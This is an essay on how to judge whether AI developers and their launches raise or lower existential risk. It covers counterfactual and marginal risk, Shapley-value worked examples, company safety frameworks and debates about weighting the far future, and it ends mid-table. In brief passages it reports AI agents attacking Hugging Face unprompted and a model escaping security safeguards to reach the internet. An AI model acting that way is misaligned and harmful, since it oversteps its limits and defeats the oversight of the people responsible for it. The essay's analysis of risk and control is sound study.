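# Does an Actor Raise or Lower AI Existential Risk? Judging Companies, Product Launches and Public Warnings

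## What the dispute is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Many researchers, campaigners and company founders say they want to reduce that risk, but they disagree about which of their own activities do so. OpenAI is the standard case. Its founders set it up in 2015, saying that human-level AI could do enormous damage if built or used wrongly. On 30 November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people came to use. On ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the original as a "bumbling preview" and wrote that AI now needs limits "to ensure that people stay in control", according to Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4*.

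People who share the fear judge a release like that in opposite ways. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours once asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that makes AI more powerful, and published the eleven replies as *Anonymous advice*. One respondent condemned "showing off really exciting capabilities" because it draws newcomers into the field, and making AI companies look profitable because it draws in money and imitators. This respondent thought that both bring dangerous systems closer and that nobody has a plan for surviving them. Another thought that heavy spending on large models now might leave less room for a sudden leap in spending later. The world would then have longer with systems just short of the dangerous ones, so more people would pay attention, researchers could run experiments and institutions could adapt. Neither respondent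 was discussing ChatGPT in particular, but both arguments apply to it.

### The basic terms

*Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, and the term also covers the research and investment that let them do more. *Safety research* is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent catastrophe. *Alignment research* is the part of safety research concerned with the goals a system ends up pursuing. Many projects are both capabilities work and safety research, but a technique for training a larger model on the same budget is capabilities work, while a method for catching a model that deceives its testers is safety research.

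A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models among the most capable of the day, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI safety researchers). *Timelines* are estimates of how long AI will take to match or exceed people at most important work, so a person with short timelines expects this soon. Writers often call AI at that level artificial general intelligence (AGI) and AI far beyond it superintelligence.

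Most of the catastrophes in question would start with developers losing control of a very capable system or with somebody deliberately using one to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists both risks along with economic disruption, which could be severe without being existential.

The people who fear AI and the people who build it overlap heavily, which may seem odd to an outsider. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Scott Alexander illustrated this on his blog Astral Codex Ten by asking readers to picture oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties. At the time, two of the biggest AI safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest capabilities companies. Alexander could see a case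 for the arrangement, since the people who build aeroplanes also try to stop them from crashing. But many safety researchers believe that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system and that the best hope is to delay one until somebody does. Helping to build it faster seems to work against that goal.

### Five routes from an action to the risk

An action can affect existential risk from AI by changing when advanced AI arrives, who builds it, how hard developers compete, how much safety knowledge exists by then, or how governments and the public respond. Most significant actions change several of these at once.

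Timing gets the most attention, and it affects risk in several ways. One of the 80,000 Hours respondents, who thought the considerations on each side were about equally weighty, considered it bad that shorter timelines would leave less time for alignment research, for governance, and for safety-minded people to reach positions of influence. The respondent considered it good that fewer actors would be building AGI during the critical period. Shorter timelines would also leave less time for geopolitics to change, but the respondent could not tell whether that was good or bad.

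Alexander's essay imagines that campaigners shame AI companies into slowing down. Shame works best on companies that already take the danger seriously, so the lead passes to the ones just behind them, which care less. Alexander asks whether we would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048. If the builder's caution matters more than four or eight extra years, the answer is OpenAI in 2040. Alexander says that he made up the dates, and that with 2030 and 2060 the answer might change, because thirty more years could improve alignment methods so much that even a sceptical company would take notice. Anyone using the argument therefore has to estimate how many years a slowdown would gain and how much less careful the next company in line would be. The second estimate can go out of date. The thought experiment treats OpenAI as the most careful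 of the three, but in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei warns against treating this as one company's failure.

Competition matters because a developer that fears losing has a reason to give up caution for speed. Alexander expects that racing companies would still do the basic safety work their products need to function, but would skimp on more distant or theoretical dangers. A team with a clear lead could take its time. On this view, even a careful new entrant adds to the danger, because it gives everyone else another rival to beat. Competition may also spread good habits. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals copy safety practices that win recruits, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a critic who shares the concern about AI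 risk, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is thereby pulling others into two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is not worth it while even the best available practice is inadequate.

How much researchers know when dangerous systems arrive depends on how many researchers there are, how long they have worked, and what they have had to experiment on. There is a tradeoff between the last two because capable models are the most informative to study, so delaying them gives researchers more time but less to learn from. One 80,000 Hours respondent illustrated this with a hypothetical problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world where humanity lasts 5 years after the first AGI before somebody destroys everything. If progress is steady, researchers can solve half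 the problem in those 5 years, but the other half takes 10 years of work before the AGI arrives. An AGI that arrives sooner is therefore too early, even though studying it speeds up the work. This conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the same problem took only 5 years with an AGI, researchers could in principle solve all of it after the AGI arrived, and a head start would matter much less.

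Governments can slow an industry a great deal. Alexander cites the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power, and adds that American rules would not bind China. Companies and campaigners influence whether governments adopt such rules, sometimes with the opposite effect from the one they intended. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, says that some of the least sensible voices dominated the warnings of 2023 and 2024, using sensational language and calling for extreme action, and that a backlash was bound to follow.

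Rules can also favour the companies that ask for them. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown among the largest developers would consolidate their power while smaller firms are trying to catch up. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried that industry will write the rules for itself. He says in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public, and that business loses power as an issue gains political importance. This is a reason to doubt that capture is under way, but it doesn't address the concern Allyn reports, because a slowdown could entrench the largest developers even if nobody intended it to.

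### What people actually disagree about

Most disagreements about a particular company, job or campaign are about the size or direction of the effect through one of these routes. For example, the 80,000 Hours respondent with the 20-year problem held that capabilities work hastens the end, and that this effect seems to "completely dominate" benefits such as influence over colleagues. Another respondent pointed out that the incentives for capabilities work are already enormous, far beyond what a few worried recruits could add. These two disagree about how much one more person speeds up AI, though they could agree that faster AI is worse. If the speed-up is tiny, even modest benefits from having concerned people inside the companies can decide the matter.

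Amodei's estimate of what a pause would achieve has changed. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares learning about those dangers from such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that models had become a rich source of insight into what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He had also become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development. Someone who wanted a pause in 2023 could accept all of this about 2026 and still think that the earlier years could have produced more safety knowledge and political preparation than Amodei believes, because some theoretical work doesn't need a capable model and legislation takes years.

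Two people can agree on how a delay would affect existential risk and still disagree about whether it is worth it, because one gives more weight to the diseases that AI might otherwise cure in the meantime.

### The main camps

Some people want to slow or stop the development of advanced AI until somebody knows how to control it. Others, such as Anthropic, take part in development to steer it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Accelerationists want to speed AI up for its benefits and count each year of delay as a loss. Amodei, who is not an accelerationist, gives an example of such a loss when he recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. Still others doubt that anyone can know the net effect of most actions. One 80,000 Hours respondent, for example,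 thought that people can tell little about whether a project is good or bad from the label "capabilities".

The boundaries between these positions are loose. Amodei is among those who try to steer AI development, and he now also wants it to slow down. The respondent who saw capabilities work as hastening existential catastrophe made an exception for research that follows from alignment work and stays strictly private.

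In late 2026, leading AI companies whose own leaders warn of catastrophe have begun to hold back some of their work. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until January at the earliest. Avery Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports both decisions and says both companies acknowledge a competitive disadvantage. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in September that he agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier",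 according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These are partial measures. UA.News notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which the company announced eleven days after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the hardware AI developers use, does not think the industry needs to slow down at all.

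## Counterfactual, marginal and shared responsibility: what an actor's net effect is

When one frontier developer holds back a model, its rivals may carry on. If they do, the delay helps only to the extent that the missing model would have added to the danger, or that the delay changes what the rivals do. Judging a company, a job or a product launch takes the same kind of comparison between two worlds. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes the counterfactual impact of an agent as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without the agent. With existential risk in place of value, the subtraction gives the actor's net effect:

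*net effect = existential risk with the actor − existential risk without the actor*

An actor's net effect is positive if it makes catastrophe more likely than in the counterfactual, the world without that actor. The counterfactual has to include what others would have done differently: who would have hired the actor's staff, where its investors would have put their money, and whether its rivals would have taken more time.

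Comparing the world with and without an actor requires specifying what to remove and when. Removing OpenAI from history in 2015 would also remove ChatGPT, much of the investment that followed it and probably Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Closing OpenAI tomorrow would undo none of that, and its staff could join competitors. So someone can believe that founding OpenAI was a disaster and also that closing it now would do little good.

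Total risk is the chance of catastrophe from all developers combined. Average risk is that total divided by the number of developers, and it doesn't measure how the risk would change if a particular developer left. The marginal effect is the difference one more actor makes, given what everyone else does. Simple calculations of it hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, so they leave out rivals speeding up in response to the newcomer. The net effect includes that response. Total risk can be very high even when each company's net effect is small.

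A company's net effect is also different from how responsibly it behaves. A careful company can still raise the risk by adding to the competition, and a reckless one might have little effect if it never gets near the frontier.

### "Someone else would do it"

People who think an actor's net effect is small usually argue that somebody else would have done the same thing. Replaceability is the extent to which this is true. Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Either man would have invented it without the other, so each one's counterfactual impact is zero.

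An actor's net effect is zero only if a substitute would arrive at the same time and do the work in the same way. With AI, the substitute would usually arrive later. If a company's withdrawal would delay a dangerous system by a year, its presence brings the danger a year closer, and its net effect depends on what people would have done with that year. The substitute may also be more or less careful. In Scott Alexander's thought experiment, Facebook replaces OpenAI, but four years later and with less care.

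How much a company's withdrawal would delay AI development depends on how close the runner-up is. If three companies are within weeks of one another, losing one delays very little. But if the others have mostly been copying the leader, the leader's withdrawal could slow them all.

An actor's counterfactual impact also depends on how the substitute would otherwise use its money or time. Sempere imagines that the Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to a bednet distribution to which Britain's aid department would otherwise have given $500,000. The department now spends its $500,000 on something half as valuable. The foundation's counterfactual impact is its own $1 million, minus the $500,000 that the nets would have received anyway, plus $250,000 for the good the department does elsewhere, or $750,000 in all. Similarly, when an engineer turns down a job at a frontier developer, the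 next applicant takes it and gives up whatever he or she would have done instead. If that was safety research, the refusal may have done more harm than good. If it was the same work at a rival, the rival now has a vacancy, and the chain continues until someone leaves a job outside the field or a post stays empty.

### A worked example with three developers

Suppose three developers are each trying to build AI capable of killing everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and a 10% chance of aligning its system well enough that it doesn't kill everyone. The developers are equally likely to be first, and the first system built determines whether everyone dies, because an aligned system would prevent misaligned ones from arising later.

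A catastrophe requires that at least one developer succeeds and that the first system is misaligned. With *n* developers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.2ⁿ, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Number of developers | Chance that somebody builds lethal AI | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
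| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer is exactly as dangerous as the first, yet it adds only 2.88 percentage points of risk. It makes a difference only when both of the others fail, which happens 4% of the time, and 4% of 72% is 2.88%. Each of the three can treat itself as the third and make the same calculation. Their marginal effects sum to 8.64 points, but the total risk is 89.28%, so about 80 points are not included in any developer's marginal effect. If all three go ahead because their own contributions are small, they create that 89.28% risk, which would have been zero if none had gone ahead.

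Catastrophe in this example is overdetermined, meaning that several actors would each be enough to cause it. Overdetermination matters little when the risks are small. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 points, almost a third of it. One of three equally risky developers therefore adds about a third of the total risk when the risks are low, but far less than a third when they are very high. A developer's marginal effect also looks better the more dangerous its rivals are.

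Correlation shrinks the number further. Developers use similar technology, so if one can build a lethal system, the others are more likely to be able to as well. In the extreme case where either all three can or none can, the risk is 72% however many try, so the second and third add nothing to it.

Accounting for other omissions raises the estimate. The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the third developer. Suppose its arrival makes everyone hurry, and the chance of alignment drops from 10% to 5%. The risk becomes 94.24%, and the third developer's net effect is 7.84 points. Or suppose that two developers would have a 30% chance of agreeing to stop, but three would have only a 20% chance. The risk then rises from about 60.5% to about 71.4%, a net effect of nearly 11 points. So a modest effect on competition or on the prospects of an agreement can easily outweigh the 2.88 points from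 simply adding a project. A newcomer that was much more likely than its rivals to align its system could also lower the total risk.

### Dividing the risk into shares

The 80 points are missing because of how each actor's contribution was counted, and the standard solution in game theory is the Shapley value. This is the amount an actor adds when it joins those already present, averaged over every order in which the actors could arrive one at a time. In the example, a developer is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its share is the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.88, which is 29.76 points. The three developers' shares add up to the full 89.28.

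Sempere argues for the Shapley value on the ground that only it meets a few plausible requirements. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable actors must get equal shares, an actor who never makes a difference must get nothing, and it must not matter who came first. In his AI example, ten people each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, which he puts at 10 million units. If any one of them had held back, the other nine would still have released it, so each person's counterfactual effect is zero. The Shapley value assigns each person 1 million units of the damage.

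The shares are equal in these examples because the actors are identical. If one of the three developers instead has only a 20% chance of building lethal AI, while the others keep their 80%, the total risk is 87.12%. That developer's Shapley share is 7.44 percentage points and the others' shares are 39.84 points each, whereas simple averaging would assign each of the three 29.04 points.

In the original example, a board deciding whether to close its company while both rivals carry on needs the 2.88, corrected for how the rivals would react. A government that could stop all three companies needs the 89.28. The 29.76 is a way to divide blame, or perhaps a bill for damages, among the three. It doesn't predict the result of any decision, because no choice available to anyone changes the risk by that amount.

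Sempere disagrees and thinks people should also use Shapley values to choose what to do. He imagines twenty people who can either join a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or do separate projects worth 10 units each. Anyone who maximises counterfactual impact joins, because the project would fail without them. All twenty join and produce 100 units, when they could have produced 200 separately. With Shapley values, each person compares a 5-unit share of the joint project with 10 units from a separate one, and works alone.

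The method goes wrong, however, when other people have already committed to a choice. Suppose that a donor with $5,000 can fund either a project that saves three lives, which another donor is 99.9% certain to fund anyway, or a project that saves one life and has no other funder. A simple Shapley calculation splits the three lives between the two willing donors, crediting each with 1.5, so it ranks the first project higher even though the donor's money would almost certainly save nobody there. The obvious fix is to treat firmly committed people as part of the fixed background and divide the credit or blame among the rest. For the third developer, whose two rivals will go ahead whatever happens, this gives 2.88 points again.

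So a lot depends on whether the rivals would really continue regardless of what the company does. A company that assumes they would will find its own contribution small and carry on, which gives the others a reason to assume the same about it. The companies in this example should be able to avoid that, because a 72% chance of killing everyone ought to deter even a developer with no competitors, whose owners would die too. If all three believed the numbers, each would be glad to stop if it could trust the others to stop, so they would need mutual assurance. If they believed the risk was low and the profits high, each might prefer to continue whatever the others did. Assurance wouldn't be enough then, and somebody would have to change the incentives or enforce a rule.

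Calculating Shapley values also requires estimating the risk for every combination of developers, and nobody has a good estimate for even one. Three developers give eight combinations, including a world with Anthropic but without OpenAI or Google, and ten developers give 1,024.

### Is a small marginal risk an excuse?

AI companies have a practical interest in this question because a developer that judges itself by marginal risk can go ahead even when the total risk is appalling. Critics think this is a terrible standard.

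They start with an analogy. Imagine a laboratory so careless with viruses that every month it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic. If its director learned that another laboratory was equally careless, nobody would think that this made the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. The analogy is weaker than it looks, though, because it isn't a case of overdetermination. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic and two have a 21.4% chance between them, so the second laboratory's conduct would also be wrong on a marginal analysis.

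The nuclear and transport industries also use the concept of marginal risk, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). For instance, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. They find similar reasoning in research on viruses, where people sometimes regard one more laboratory as a small addition if several already handle the same virus, but regulators supervise that research far more strictly than they supervise frontier AI.

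Williams and colleagues give a legal example that tests the excuse better. A miner works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can correctly say that he would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. I think this is the right way to treat the companies. Each one wronged the miner, although none could have saved him by taking precautions on its own, so an actor can be to blame for a harm even if it had no net effect on whether the harm occurred.

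Critics also argue that developers would be sensible to agree that none of them will build a system with an unacceptable risk. A norm that lets each developer proceed if its own addition is small makes such an agreement harder to reach, because no developer is ever held responsible for the total risk. This is an objection to marginal risk as a rule for the industry, and it can hold even if a particular company has calculated its own effect correctly. A company might also reason as though it were choosing for every developer in its position, and the relevant figure in the three-developer example would then be 89.28 points.

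Small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each is within a set limit. A company whose next model would add too much risk can instead release two smaller upgrades in the same period, each of which passes. If ten companies each add one percentage point in a month, the total rises by about ten points, though each has stayed within its limit. The choice of baseline can hide this increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. With the second, every release raises the baseline for the next. The paper's review of frontier safety policies found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

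Even when the marginal figure is accurate, it may not be small enough to be reassuring. With about eight billion people alive, 2.88 percentage points of extinction risk amounts to about 230 million expected deaths.

Many people at AI companies would answer that none of this applies to their reasons for working there. They believe that they lower the risk overall, rather than adding only a little harm, and that their net effect is therefore negative in the terms used here. Amodei argues along these lines when he writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He thinks that when a sizeable number of actors can build it, it matters enormously how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

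A company can legitimately reply that it lowers the risk, and arguments against "everyone else is doing it" don't refute that. But this is a much stronger claim than saying it adds little risk, which only requires showing that others would do the same. The company has to show that its influence on how AI gets built outweighs whatever it adds to the speed and the competition. Anthropic has used both arguments. Its case for existing is that it improves the odds, while its 2025 safety policy relied explicitly on its marginal contribution being small.

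### What the companies' safety frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen AI organisations had published safety frameworks setting out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what protections they will apply. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) added a clause under which OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's summary of the clause, "we may adjust our requirements". Having to stay more protective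 than the rival does restrict OpenAI, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the behaviour of a less careful company, so the minimum falls again if that company gets worse.

The clause may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still applying it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Safeguards at this level are expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer whose competitors don't have that expense has a motive to conclude that its own safeguards make little difference.

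Google DeepMind made its safety commitments more dependent on what competitors do, then partly reversed this, according to Williams and colleagues, who compare three versions of its safety framework. The first, from 2024, didn't mention competitors. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted this sentence in version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, but kept the option of adjusting its security levels when a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. In the same version, it also wrote that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them.

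Meta's February 2025 framework contains a nearly pure counterfactual test. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two equally capable models could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applies the test.

Anthropic has changed the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But it also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones,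 since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. I describe *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build protections while others continue with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

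Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on where competitors stand. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it promises to match those protections and to delay until it has done so. Neither promise covers the case where rivals are close behind and careless, which is also where each developer's marginal effect looks smallest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

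Anthropic has at least made it harder to use the marginal-risk argument without disclosing it. The company has committed to saying when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total. If it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk while the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, what the benefits are and what it has done to encourage regulation. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must both approve the report, not just the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that rewriting the policy was better than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow, but raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

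All these clauses assume that lowering one's safeguards to a rival's level leaves the total risk roughly unchanged. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could often know this. It would have to measure a competitor's model from outside, when measuring its own is already difficult, and judge protections that the competitor may keep secret. The assumption can also be false. A terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous, may find it hard to switch, or may get more help from two models together than from either alone. Accidental harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people exposed. The assumption is weakest for loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second could double that chance, so at low levels of risk the second developer adds about as much as the first. Escaped systems might even cooperate.

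Companies sometimes do more than this logic requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed its next model without a prior safety incident, and Amodei called the delay proactive. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

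## Whether effects on existential risk should outweigh all others

Suppose an AI company employs thousands of people, makes a product that helps millions, and adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. That is 800,000 expected deaths. Few products save that many lives, and the figure excludes people not yet born. So even on conventional moral views, a company's effect on existential risk can outweigh its profits, jobs and ordinary harms, as long as the effect isn't extremely small.

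Some philosophers go further and hold that existential risk should outweigh everything else, even a cure for all disease that arrives years sooner.

### The argument from the size of the future

This stronger claim rests on four premises:

1. Humanity's future could contain vastly more people than are alive today.
2. Those people's lives would be worth living and matter as much as ours.
3. An existential catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of that value for ever, while other events change only a small part of it.
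4. People should choose by expected value, so a small change in the probability of an enormous loss can matter more than a large and certain benefit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) quantified the first premise in *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars and that an average star could support 10 billion people. Each second of delay in settling those stars would then lose the potential for more than 10 trillion lives. If computers could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

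This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, whereas galaxies last billions of years. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This follows if a good future would last at least a billion years and each year is worth about the same, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. (Writers often use "astronomical waste" for what extinction would cost, but strictly it means the cost of delay, as a reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* explains.)

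Bostrom's rule for acting on the argument, known as maxipok, is that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone judging a company by maxipok would consider only its net effect on existential risk. Its jobs and products would count only if they changed that risk.

The fourth premise is harder to defend when the probabilities are tiny. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out that with the largest estimates of the future population, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of eventually leading to global disaster, so nobody could live by such calculations. Häggström thinks the risk from AI is now in double-digit percentages, which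 is far too high for this problem to arise. But one engineer or one newspaper article may have only a minute effect on that risk, so the argument is stronger for a frontier developer than for most individuals.

### If the danger never ends

The third premise assumes that humanity would have a long future if it survived AI. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high have little justification for assuming this. Riley Harris summarises the argument.

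Suppose that every century is equally valuable and that humanity has the same chance of dying out in each. If that chance is 20%, humanity can expect to last only a few more centuries, so preventing extinction now gains a few centuries rather than a billion years. In this model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is as valuable as halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk altogether is worth one century, however high the risk was.

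The model also implies that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth 1% divided by the risk per century, measured in centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, that is a twentieth of a century, or five years. At 2%, it is 50 years. For the reduction to be worth Bostrom's 10 million years, the risk would have to be about one in ten million per century.

Someone who thinks the risk is high now can still place a large value on reducing it by assuming that the risk will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and examines three arguments for it. The first is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but he finds no precise version of this convincing. The second, which he considers the best, is that richer societies will spend more on safety. He replies that the worst risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that more spending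 may not be enough to contain them. The third is that settling other planets would protect humanity, but he thinks this would do little against engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

Readers of Harris's summary complained that Thorstad had left the most important argument to a footnote. This is the argument that an aligned superintelligence would end the other dangers, as many people who worry about AI expect. Another reader replied that this idea was popular only in a few subcultures and had little support. But anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone already believes it could be extraordinarily powerful, so it isn't a great leap to suppose that an aligned system could stop people from releasing a plague.

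The case for caution doesn't depend on the much bolder assumption that the risk stays near one in ten million per century for a billion years. If the risk after AI fell to 1% per century, cutting the risk now by one percentage point would add about 100 years to humanity's expected future. That is far less than 10 million years, but longer than the pauses most campaigners propose. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that existential risk should outweigh everything than against the claim that it should outweigh a few years of delay.

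### Futures that are neither ruined nor ideal

Maxipok also treats all outcomes without an existential catastrophe as equally good. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a paper by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives an example in which this leads to a bad choice. Suppose there is a 1% risk that terrorists will wipe out humanity with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government could eliminate that risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is 99% of its potential without the world government and 95% with it. Maxipok still favours the world government, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

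MacAskill and Assadi think maxipok depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, which is that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. If this were true, the only useful thing anyone could do for the long-term future would be to make a near-best future more likely. Dichotomy might be true if any competent civilisation eventually discovered what is valuable and pursued it. They object that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Dichotomy might also be true if one use of resources were vastly better than all the others, so that a civilisation either found it or wasted nearly everything. They reply that different groups would probably control different parts of space. If a third of them found the best use, the future would be about a third as good as it could be.

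A defender of maxipok could give up Dichotomy and argue that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, because the effects of dictatorships and wars fade over thousands of years. But Forethought considers it at least as likely as extinction that some values or institutions will become permanent this century. An AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check that its goals had not changed, so the constitution might last as long as the civilisation did. The same stability could keep existential risk low for a very long time, as the time of perils hypothesis requires. People who rely on this stability to answer Thorstad should therefore also worry about which institutions it would preserve.

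An AI developer could lower the chance of extinction by getting far ahead of careless rivals, and in doing so give a handful of people lasting control over everybody else. That control would count in the company's net effect on existential risk only if it were bad enough to be an existential catastrophe itself, not if it made the future only somewhat worse. MacAskill and Assadi want to give weight to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Their objection doesn't restore the importance of ordinary profits or jobs, which rarely come near that threshold.

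### Counting only the people alive today

The second premise gives future people the same weight as present ones. Person-affecting views hold instead that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On these views, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss.

On a person-affecting view, effects on existential risk may not outweigh all others, as Bostrom pointed out in 2003. If nobody now alive could hope to benefit from a cosmic future, each person would lose about 40 years of life on average to extinction, a disaster comparable to poverty or disease. But if technology might extend lives enormously, people alive today would gain a great deal if it arrived before they died. The risk of extinction would then have to be weighed against the certainty of more deaths from old age if the technology is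 delayed.

About 170,000 people die every day, a figure central to Bostrom's case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If AI would end nearly all deaths, each year of delay would let about 0.75% of humanity die, while extinction would kill everyone. A year's delay would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it allows if it cut the risk of extinction by roughly 0.75 percentage points.

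The exact figure is lower when the risk is high, because the people who die during the delay might not have survived the launch anyway. With a 20% risk, launching now saves 80% of people. If the launch is delayed by a year, 0.75% of people die before it happens, so the risk must fall to about 19.4% to save the same share.

| Risk of extinction if developers launch now | Cut needed from a year's delay, with 0.75% of people dying each year | Cut needed in Bostrom's model, with 2.5% dying each year |
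|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
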